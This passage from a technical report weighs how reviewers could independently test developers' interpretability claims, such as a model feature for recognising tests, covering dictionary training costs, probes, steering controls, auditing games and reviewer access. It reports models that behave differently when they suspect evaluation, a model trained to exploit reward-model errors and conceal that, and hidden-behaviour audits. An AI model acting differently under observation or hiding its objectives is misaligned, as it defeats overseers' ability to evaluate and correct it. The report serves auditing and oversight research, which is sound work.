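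Nesting doesn't remove the need for several seeds either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. McDougall and colleagues used nested training for Google's Gemma 3 dictionaries, but list whether it solves feature splitting as an open question.

### Small runs that predict a larger one

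Before paying for a wide dictionary, a reviewer can train several narrow ones and estimate whether the wide one would contain the concept. This takes a set of control concepts with known frequencies, for example 20 each at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million tokens. For each dictionary in the series, the reviewer records which controls have a feature, then fits a curve to the results. A simple curve that agrees with Anthropic's frequency rule is:

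chance of a feature = pN / (1 + pN)

Here p is the concept's frequency and N is the number of live features. If the controls fit this curve, and every feature is live, the chances are:

| Features | Concept at 1 in 1 million | Concept at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2% | 62% |
| 131,072 | 12% | 93% |
| 262,144 | 21% | 96% |
| 1 million | 51% | 99% |
| 16 million | 94% | nearly 100% |

The right-hand column shows why it's usually better to spend money on text than on width. Raising the concept's frequency from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 makes a dictionary with 131,072 features about as likely to contain the concept as one with 16 million features at the original frequency. The curve is an assumption, and the reviewer should test it by fitting it to the other pilots and checking how well it predicts the widest pilot's results. Extrapolating from 262,144 to 1 million features is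 then fairly safe, but extrapolating to 16 million, a factor of 64, is much riskier.

Splitting can make the prediction wrong. When Bussmann and colleagues widened their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, ordinary ones often did worse on tests of specific concepts, while nested ones mostly improved or held steady. In a series of ordinary dictionaries, a concept might therefore seem to disappear when it has only split across several features. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by using nested dictionaries, or by scoring the best group of five features as well as the best single one.

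Finding the disputed concept in one of the pilots already supports the claim that it is present. If it doesn't turn up, the reviewer can use the predicted chance of finding it in the main run to judge in advance how much a failure there would mean.

### Starting from a finished dictionary

A warm start can save far more training than any of these methods. The reviewer starts from a dictionary that someone else has trained for the same model or a closely related one, instead of from random values.

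Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested how well dictionaries trained on a base language model work on its chat version. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, a dictionary trained on the base model reconstructed most of the chat model's activations about as well as one trained on the chat model itself. It failed on fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly came from line breaks or tokens at the start of a text. The researchers fixed this for Mistral by fine-tuning the base dictionary on 5 million of the chat model's activations, which made it about as good as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

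At the same ratio, a warm start for 16 million features would need 250 million tokens instead of 40 billion. The GPU time would cost about $710, but the reviewer would still need around 50 GPUs with 80 GB each to hold the weights and optimiser. The ratio comes from dictionaries with only about 131,000 features. The researchers measured reconstruction and sparsity, but not whether people could interpret the fine-tuned features.

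Transfer can also fail, as it did for an early Gemma model whose weights had changed an unusual amount between the base and chat versions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that success depended on the model and how its developers had fine-tuned it. Some individual features seemed to carry over even where the dictionary reconstructed the new activations poorly. Failed transfer is a particular concern for safety claims because, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, fine-tuning introduces many of the behaviours people most want to understand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became more aware of evaluations during post-training, so a dictionary trained on its base model might have had only a weak feature for that awareness, or none.

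The main drawback of a warm start is that the copy inherits the original's features. A feature that is active once in 100 million tokens would be active only two or three times in a fine-tuning run of 250 million tokens, so it would hardly change. Its survival would be little evidence that an independent run would have learned it. Features can stay close to their starting points even in longer runs. In the four-layer dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues built from single-layer ones, the features still pointed in fairly similar directions at the end of training. They take this as a sign that the starting features were good approximations, but it could also mean that training tends to keep features near wherever they start.

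A rough calculation shows how much evidence the reviewer loses. Suppose a real feature has a 95% chance of appearing in the second dictionary, whether that dictionary has a random or a warm start. If the developer's feature was an accident of training, suppose it has a 5% chance of appearing after a random start but an 80% chance of surviving a warm one. Starting from even odds, finding the feature again gives:

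- **Random start:** 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95% that the feature is real.
- **Warm start:** 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

All of these percentages are guesses except the even starting odds, but the warm start would have to change the dictionary a lot before the two results were comparable.

Reviewers can recover some independence by deleting the disputed feature and its close neighbours from the copied dictionary, replacing them with random directions, and fine-tuning on text that contains the concept. If the feature returns, that is better evidence than if it had survived fine-tuning without being deleted. It is still weaker evidence than a fresh run would give, because the remaining features were trained alongside the deleted one and leave unreconstructed the part of the model's activations that it used to represent.

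Warm starts are more useful for questions other than whether the original feature was an accident. If a developer releases a new snapshot of a model and repeats an old claim, the reviewer can fine-tune the old dictionary on the new activations and check whether the feature still has the same effect. McDougall and colleagues started their chat dictionaries from the base versions, and they value this comparability. A warm start from the developer's dictionary is a poor choice for testing claims that a feature is absent, because the new dictionary will probably have the same gaps.

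### Short fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Ordinary training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations, even where an error makes no difference to the model's output. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage that also takes the output into account. For the last 25 million tokens, the loss becomes:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

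KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when it runs on the reconstruction instead of the original activation. The factor α is the reconstruction error divided by KL, recalculated for every batch so that both parts count equally.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this short stage cut spliced loss by 20–50%. At most sparsity levels, it did at least as well as training on the predictions from start to finish, which takes much more compute. But with only 20 active features per token, it hadn't converged and did worse.

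Karvonen got more than half of the benefit from a very small adjustment to the dictionary's weights, which suggests that much of the error was simple and easy to correct. The improvement therefore probably doesn't come from learning new concepts. In tests of features from dictionaries that keep the k largest scores, some kinds of intervention worked better after fine-tuning and others worked worse.

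This fine-tuning stage therefore doesn't help test a presence claim. It can help test an effect claim, depending on how the reviewer intervenes. If the reviewer subtracts a feature's direction from the original activation, the dictionary's reconstruction error doesn't enter the experiment, so fine-tuning adds little. It matters when the reviewer runs the model on the reconstructions, for instance to see whether it still expresses suspicion on test transcripts. Fine-tuning then reduces the effect of reconstruction error, which makes the disputed feature's effect easier to see. Because fine-tuning can shift the directions, the reviewer should match the feature to the developer's again afterwards.

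This stage requires more access than the others because training has to send corrections back through the rest of the model, which can't be done with stored activations alone. According to Karvonen, this takes about four times as much compute as an ordinary pass. For 25 million tokens on Kimi K2, that would be 16 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed. But an inference server isn't built for backward passes, and slower research code could raise this to about 320 GPU-hours, or $940. McDougall and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning for only a few of their Gemma 3 dictionaries.

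### Practising on another model

If the developer hasn't granted access yet, the reviewer can start on an open-weight model, or on a smaller model from the same family if one is available. The reviewer may not have to pay for GPU time, because Google and Alibaba have published dictionaries for many of their open models.

He et al. ran Qwen3 chat models on a written refusal of a hacking request and looked for features that were active often and strongly on the words of the refusal. They then used the selected features to steer the models towards refusing. A reviewer could rehearse the same steps for test awareness, to check whether the text, the search and the steering code work before using expensive time on the target model.

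There is some reason to expect the results to carry over. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that small and large language models represent features in very similar ways. They used a simple learned map between the two models' activations to move a dictionary from a small model to a larger one. Starting from the transferred dictionary could cut the cost of training on the larger model by 50%. If the reviewer trained the small dictionary, this starting point would also avoid the developer's choices, so agreement with the developer's feature would be stronger evidence.

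Success on a stand-in model is mainly evidence that the method works. A claim about test awareness depends on what the target model learned in training, and the stand-in differs in size, training data and post-training. Finding a test-awareness feature in a Qwen model shows that a dictionary of that width, trained on that text, can capture the concept when a model represents it, but not that the target model represents it or that suppressing it there would change behaviour. A failure is even harder to interpret, because a small model may not recognise tests at all.

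The most useful rehearsal is one where the reviewer already knows what the dictionary should contain. The reviewer can fine-tune the open model to behave differently whenever a prompt contains some subtle sign of a test, confirm that its behaviour has changed, and check whether the dictionary has a feature for that sign. If it does, a later failure on the target model is less likely to be due to the method.

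### A plan at one-tenth of the cost

Suppose a developer reports that its model has a feature for "this is a test", and that suppressing the feature makes the model misbehave more. The model has Kimi K2's shape, and the reviewer can run it, read its activations, modify them and send corrections back through it. One-tenth of the GPU budget for the 16-million-feature run is about $11,300, which would pay for this plan:

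| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Rehearse on an open model with 8 billion parameters | 70 |
| Generate 30 million tokens of agent transcripts | 50 |
| Train the pilot series at two layers | 150 |
| Train a narrow dictionary with three seeds | 75 |
| Train a nested dictionary with 1 million features and three seeds | 1,150 |
| Fine-tune one seed on the model's predictions | 320 |
| Run the steering tests | 60 |
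| Reserve for failed runs (100%) | 1,875 |
| **Total** | **3,750** |

At $2.95 an hour, the total is about $11,000. The steps are in this order so that the reviewer can stop or change course early:

1. In the rehearsal, the reviewer checks that the method finds a sign of testing planted in the open model. If it doesn't, the reviewer fixes the method first.
2. The pilots show which of the two layers represents the concept more clearly and how likely a dictionary with 1 million features is to contain it. If the predicted chance is below about 90%, the reviewer adds more text about tests.
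3. The three narrow dictionaries test the presence claim. The reviewer looks for a feature, or a small group, that is active on held-out test suites but not on genuine sessions in the same format. By this point the plan has used about 345 GPU-hours, or $1,000. If the claim is only about presence and at least two seeds agree, the reviewer can stop here.
4. The nested dictionaries use mostly general text, with a few percent of transcripts from tests and real use. They show whether the feature also appears when it has to compete with everything else the model represents, and how often it is active in ordinary conversations.
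5. For the effect claim, the reviewer runs 200 test scenarios without changes. In each of the three nested dictionaries, the reviewer then suppresses the test features and, separately, five unrelated groups of similar strength. That makes 19 versions of each scenario. At 10,000 tokens per reply, the model writes 38 million tokens in total.
6. The fine-tuned copy provides a cross-check. The reviewer runs the model on its reconstructions, with and without the test features, and compares how often it voices suspicion.

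The plan does not start retraining from the developer's dictionary, because agreement between the two dictionaries would then add little independent evidence. If the developer offers the dictionary anyway, the reviewer can compare its directions and activations directly with those of the retrained one.

If the training code reaches only 15% of the GPUs' peak speed, the plan costs about $22,000 and the full run about $334,000, so the plan still costs less than a tenth as much. Storing the activations, which take up about 60 TB, adds $1,200 a month.

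This plan could refute a claim of absence but not confirm one, because the 1-million-feature dictionaries may lack features for less obvious signs of a test.

Staff costs fall much less than GPU costs. Three person-months at $25,000 each bring the total to about $88,000, nearly a third of the lowest estimate for the full 16-million-feature project.

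## Checks that need no new dictionary

Some claims can fail before anyone trains anything. A reviewer who can run the model and read its activations can try the developer's feature on new text, look for the concept with simpler methods, and repeat the developer's intervention with better controls. On a model shaped like Kimi K2, at the speeds and prices assumed for the full budget, each check can cost $20 or less in GPU time:

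| Check | GPU-hours | Claims it can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Run the developer's feature on 400 secret transcripts | 0.6 | presence, if the feature tracks something else; absence, if it often misses the concept |
| Find the concept's direction from 400 other transcripts | 0.6 | absence, if that direction is active where the feature is silent |
| Repeat the intervention with 19 controls | 7 | effect, if the controls change behaviour as much |

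The transcripts are 10,000 tokens long. The intervention covers 200 scenarios with 1,000-token replies. Using agent tasks with 10,000-token replies would raise the compute to about 67 GPU-hours, or $200. Writing good transcripts will probably cost far more than running them.

### Testing the feature on secret text

The reviewer leaves the developer's dictionary unchanged and writes transcripts that neither the developer nor the model has seen. For a feature labelled "this is a test", half the transcripts should be tests and half should be genuine use in the same format. The reviewer then measures the hit rate, which is the share of tests that activate the feature, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine transcripts that activate it. The transcripts have to be secret because the developer may have chosen or labelled the feature using well-known tests, and the model may have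 seen those tests in training.

The reviewer also has to decide in advance what counts as "active on a transcript". If the feature wrongly activates on one token in 100,000, and a single active token is enough for a transcript to count, it will give a false alarm on 9.5% of 10,000-token transcripts. It's best to use the developer's own rule, or to set a threshold on practice text before running the secret set.

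Suppose the feature is active on 150 of 200 tests and 10 of 200 genuine transcripts. The hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69–81%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of 3–9%. Measuring a rate p to within ±w takes about this many transcripts:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

Measuring a hit rate of 75% to within 5 percentage points takes 288 tests, and measuring it to within 2 points takes 1,800. If the feature gives no false alarms on n genuine transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 such transcripts without a false alarm.

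These numbers assume independent transcripts. If N transcripts come in groups of m versions of the same scenario, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent transcripts. With ρ = 0.3, twenty versions of each of ten scenarios are worth 30 transcripts, and the hit rate becomes 75% ± 15 points. Two versions of each of 100 scenarios are worth 154.

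The error rates also change what the developer's own figures mean. If the feature was active on a share a of the audit transcripts, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share that really contained the concept is about

(a − f) / (h − f)

If the developer reports 10%, the example's rates give a corrected share of 7%. But if the audit scenarios were subtle and the feature detects only 30% of subtle tests, the corrected share is 20%. The secret set should therefore include tests as subtle as the disputed ones.

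A harder problem is that the reviewer knows which transcripts are tests, but not which ones the model recognised as tests. If the model didn't recognise a test, a feature that stays inactive on it may be correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when they measured test awareness with natural language autoencoders, so they made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the measurement followed. When they had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within noise. A reviewer could write each secret scenario in an obvious and a realistic version and check that the feature's response also falls or stays the same on the realistic one. Transcripts in which the model states its suspicion are also useful, because a feature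 that stays inactive on those has almost certainly missed something.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) automates part of this work. It collects 15 passages that activate a feature, has a language model write ten similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages activate the feature. Some features that looked interpretable scored low. In early experiments, also giving the language model the feature's label made its passages less likely to activate the feature, which suggests that some labels are misleading. Since a safety claim relies on the label, the reviewer should write at least some of the secret text from the label alone. Ten passages are enough for a survey of many features but not for a dispute about one, because 7 hits out of 10 are compatible with a true hit rate from 40% to 89%.

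Good scores on standard benchmarks are no substitute for these checks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at recognising known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at targeted edits to the model's knowledge. Such scores are therefore very little evidence about any particular feature.

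### Finding the concept's direction without a dictionary

A reviewer who can name the concept and collect examples can look for its direction straight away. The simplest method is the difference of averages over matched pairs of texts, as in Anthropic's contrastive vectors:

v = average(x on tests) − average(x on matched controls)

The other common method is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each of the d numbers in the activation:

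probability of a test = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c))

The directions v and w both have d entries but can differ even when both are right. The difference of averages shows how the activation moves when the concept is present, while a probe also learns to cancel noise. Suppose tests move a two-number activation by (1, 0), and the noise in the two numbers is equally large, with a correlation of 0.9. The best probe then points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting part of the second number cancels some of the noise in the first. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.74. The reviewer should therefore compare the difference of averages with the feature's decoder direction and the probe with its encoder direction, using the same matching tests as for a retrained dictionary.

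The difference of averages needs surprisingly little text. If the concept moves the activation by a distance s, and the individual pairs scatter around that shift by a typical distance σ, the cosine between the estimate from n pairs and the true direction is about

1 / √(1 + σ² / (n s²))

When σ is three times s, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.73 and 100 pairs give 0.96. This fits the finding in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) that ten examples are enough to capture a steering direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise and allow stronger interventions.

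Adding more pairs doesn't help if the pairs give conflicting directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to low agreement between the differences from individual pairs, a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well. The reviewer should compute the direction separately from two halves of the pairs. If the two directions are very different, the reviewer can conclude little about the developer's feature from a poor match.

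Probes overfit easily. With 400 transcripts and 7,168 weights, a probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels, so its accuracy is informative only on test suites it wasn't trained on. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) has good controls. It compared 480 probes, built from six datasets and 80 layers, with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, probes trained on bare yes-or-no answers, and random probes. Choosing the best of that many probes also requires fresh data, because the luckiest of 480 independent random probes would typically have an AUROC of about 0.62 on 100 tests and 100 controls. AUROC is the chance that a test gets a higher score than a control, and guessing gives 0.5.

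Probes are most useful against absence claims. Suppose the developer's feature did not activate on the disputed transcripts, but a probe that detects 95% of the secret tests, with few false alarms, activates on most of those transcripts. The developer can then no longer treat the feature's inactivity as evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence against a presence claim, since it may have been trained on the wrong layer or on too little text. A low cosine similarity between the probe and the feature is not enough to refute either kind of claim, because the feature may be one of several that cover the concept.

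### Repeating the intervention with controls

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a result that a reviewer might want to repeat. When Anthropic suppressed features for fake or suspicious content and for AI safety, the model voiced far less suspicion of being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's system card separately reports the effects in staged temptations and in longer audit conversations. A reviewer should repeat both tests, because an effect could appear in only one of them.

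Suppose the developer reports that suppressing a feature raises misbehaviour from 10% to 18% across 200 scenarios. By a standard significance test, a difference this large would arise by luck about 2% of the time. But any disturbance of the same size might have the same effect, so the reviewer also suppresses other directions as controls and compares the results. If the disputed feature has a larger effect than all 19 controls, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With five controls, as in Anthropic's experiment on Claude Mythos 5, the probability is 1 in 6, the lowest this comparison can give.

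The controls should include both random directions and unrelated features. Random directions are a weak control because they often have little effect. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which changes behaviour by rotating activations within a plane, planes built from two random directions had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models. A larger effect than theirs shows mainly that the model uses the tested direction for something. Unrelated features are a stricter control because the model uses them too. For Mythos 5, even directions about trains changed the rate of misbehaviour.

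Switching off an unrelated feature usually does nothing, because the feature is inactive on the relevant tokens. To match the size of the original intervention, the reviewer should instead subtract a vector of the same length along the unrelated feature's direction, at the same tokens.

If the controls raise misbehaviour from 10% to 14% on average, only 4 percentage points of the developer's 8-point increase are specific to the feature. Reliably distinguishing the feature's 18% from a single control's 14% would take about 1,300 scenarios for each, so a 200-scenario experiment could refute a large feature-specific effect but could not measure a small one.

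Steering can also distort the measurement. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools for finding hidden behaviours in models and found that steering towards honesty often made a model admit to misalignment it didn't have. AI agents using steering followed false leads and succeeded in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat with the model. A reviewer should therefore score what the model does as well as what it says about itself, and check that its replies remain coherent.

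Even a specific effect can have more than one explanation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's test awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. A reviewer could try to tell these apart by suppressing the same directions on genuine misuse attempts. If the model is normally suspicious of these attempts and refuses, but complies once the directions are suppressed, that would support the second explanation.

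### Whether dictionaries beat simpler methods

When people can name a concept in advance, the evidence mostly favours the simpler methods. The best-known negative result came in 2025 from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, including new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

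A linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new material. The best single dictionary feature did clearly worse and couldn't fit the training set. Around 20 features together fitted it well but, contrary to the team's expectations, transferred less well to new jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this and other failures.

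Dictionaries did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. The team noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless examples, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which made the probe's later success more meaningful. A reviewer could likewise use the developer's dictionary to find accidental differences between test and control transcripts.

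Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods more broadly, on 113 classification tasks. Dictionary-based probes did worse on average than ordinary ones, including when data was scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. Simple methods also found accidental patterns in data about as well as dictionaries did. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. Reviewers therefore have good reason to expect a developer's evidence for a feature to include a comparison with an ordinary probe.

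Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that these failures all come from tasks where the researcher supplies the concept. Dictionaries have done better when researchers are looking for the concept, such as what predicts whether people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. On this view, a reviewer checking whether a model represents "this is a test" should start with a probe, while one asking what else was active in a suspicious transcript has more reason to use a dictionary.

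Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objects to the DeepMind result for another reason. He expects that even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that transfer better, so the result is weak evidence about whether the dictionaries found the right features. He also thinks interpretability is mostly valuable for overseeing a model's thinking when no data isolates the relevant part. Test awareness may be such a case. A probe trained on transcripts labelled as tests or real use could learn to detect that a scenario looks artificial, whether or not the model has concluded anything from that. A dictionary might separate the scenario's appearance from the model's conclusion, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

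### What dictionaries found in the auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is a better test of discovery because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They first taught it about 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, using synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. They then trained it to act on 47 of the errors.

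Four teams of people investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using methods that included dictionaries, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed to find the objective. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, their success doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to the dictionary.

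Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reran the game with AI agents, which can play it many times without learning the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on data that included the synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful dictionary may have been mainly a complicated way to search for those documents.

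Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder's plain-language descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The dictionary revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the reward-model errors that connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions also varied by layer. At a later layer, they mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.

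AuditBench covers more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent different tools and ran it 16 times on each model. Dictionaries helped little overall. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to complete, raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. A dictionary clearly helped on one model, which was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8, because features for AI governance and regulation led the agent to ask about policy. Two prompting tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed features for competitive programming, but the agent didn't work out what they meant, so better use of the same features might have produced better results.

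### Descriptions in plain language

A reviewer who has the developer's natural language autoencoder can use it as another check on a feature. Describing 50 activations from each of 400 transcripts, at about 500 tokens per description, would take roughly 16 GPU-hours at the decode speed assumed earlier. Training an autoencoder takes much more compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, for the main stage on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

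The descriptions also contain many false details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to make fewer false claims and to use activations from several layers and positions, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions their use to explain a model's behaviour. A description can be good enough to recover the activation without giving the reason for the behaviour, so it is better evidence of what information the activation contains than of how that information affects what the model does.

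Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A reviewer can ask an oracle whether those activations represent the situation as a test. In AuditBench, oracles were among the most useful tools that read activations, at least on the models that were easiest to audit. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), adding about 45,000 labelled dictionary features to an oracle's training barely improved auditing results and sometimes made them slightly worse. The labels cost about $1,000. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail on specific concepts. An oracle's "no" therefore needs the same test on secret text as a feature that doesn't activate.

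### Why these checks can't reveal a missing feature

The secret-text and intervention checks only test features already in the developer's dictionary, so they reveal little about the features it lacks. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of dictionary on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A reviewer of such a dictionary could confirm that every recovered feature works as labelled and still have no sign that most of the true features were missing.

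Probes can reveal more, but only about concepts the reviewer has thought of. When a probe works well and no feature matches it, the dictionary may not have missed anything. The model may represent the concept through several simpler features in the dictionary, or the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their dictionaries had failed to learn harmful intent or whether the model has no single feature for it.

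Reviewers come closest by training one probe on the original activations and another on the dictionary's reconstructions. When the DeepMind team did this, the probe on the reconstructions scored 0.048 lower in AUROC on the new material, and 0.039 lower after the team trained the dictionary further. The dictionary had therefore lost some information about harmful intent. But this doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for the concept, or that a better dictionary would find it. To show that, the reviewer has to train another dictionary and find a feature in it that captures the information missing from the developer's dictionary.

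## Which reviewers could afford it, and what access they need

Including staff, case A (one layer, 1 million features) costs $79,000 to $250,000, and case B (one layer, 16 million features) costs $280,000 to $2.7 million. Case C, which repeats case B at every layer, costs at least $1.3 million in GPU time alone. The main government reviewers could pay for case A, and probably for an efficient version of case B, but they can't buy permission to read a closed model's activations.

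### Budgets, staff and computing

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests leading models before and after release, says it receives £66 million a year (about $88 million) and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The institute also has priority access to the UK's public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The GPUs in these chips are of the same generation as the H100, so the hours in the budget should roughly apply to them. The whole machine could run case A in seven minutes and case B, with dense code, in seven hours. Case C would take 15 days with dense code, or two and a half days with ideal sparse kernels. The institute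 gives no figure for its share of Isambard-AI, but 1% of the machine for a year is about 477,000 GPU-hours. That would be enough for case C with ideal sparse kernels (332,000 GPU-hours) but not with dense code (1.97 million).

The US equivalent is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget at $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027. FedScoop reports that a congressman proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say what the centre would need. Case A would take 1–2% of the $11 million annual budget, and case B 3–25%. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If it didn't publish a replication,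 the result would do little to settle a public dispute.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so probably few have trained a dictionary. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the office's two enforcement units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Case B needs 9 to 24 person-months, so it could occupy two staff members for a year, and they already have plenty to do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for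 supervising these models by 2030.

For private evaluators of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, the cost depends mostly on how many people they can spare. At $25,000 per person-month, an evaluator with 20 people (an assumed size) would spend $6 million a year. Case A would take 1–4% of that, and case B 5–45%.

A British university group can get the computing free, though not the staff. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, offers three routes:

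- UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months. Case A fits easily, even with three seeds, inefficient code and as much again for failed runs (about 4,000 hours). Case B just misses, because it needs 11,650 hours even with ideal sparse kernels.
- UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offers 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. That covers one seed of case B, even with dense code at 15% of peak speed.
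- UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough for case C with sparse kernels. But it is meant for science priorities such as fusion and medical research, and a safety replication might not qualify.

| Reviewer | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | yes | yes | with efficient code |
| US centre | yes | yes, if the code is efficient | at least an eighth of a year's budget |
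| EU AI Office | has enough staff | has enough staff, with outside help | only by hiring a large outside team |
| Private evaluator with 20 people | yes | yes, if the code is efficient | no |
| University group, smallest route | yes | just short | no |
| University group, middle route | yes | one seed | no |

### Money or permission

More money would not let these reviewers check many more claims about closed models. The UK institute's extra £120 million would pay for case A more than 600 times, but the institute could do that work only if developers let it read activations. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't receive information about how companies train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

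Its access to the models is also insecure. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. By September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access.

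Money becomes the tighter limit for an absence claim about a whole model, where the search approaches case C. Reviewers could also run out of skilled people before they run out of money. The UK institute pays most staff up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Few people have trained a dictionary with millions of features, and a good share of them work for the developers whose claims need checking.

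### Four ways to give a reviewer access

The developer could give the reviewer the model's weights, run the reviewer's code on its own machines, share the model's activations, or train the dictionary to the reviewer's instructions.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer pays for | Main security risk | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer holds the weights | everything, plus secure hardware | theft of the whole model | that these are the right weights |
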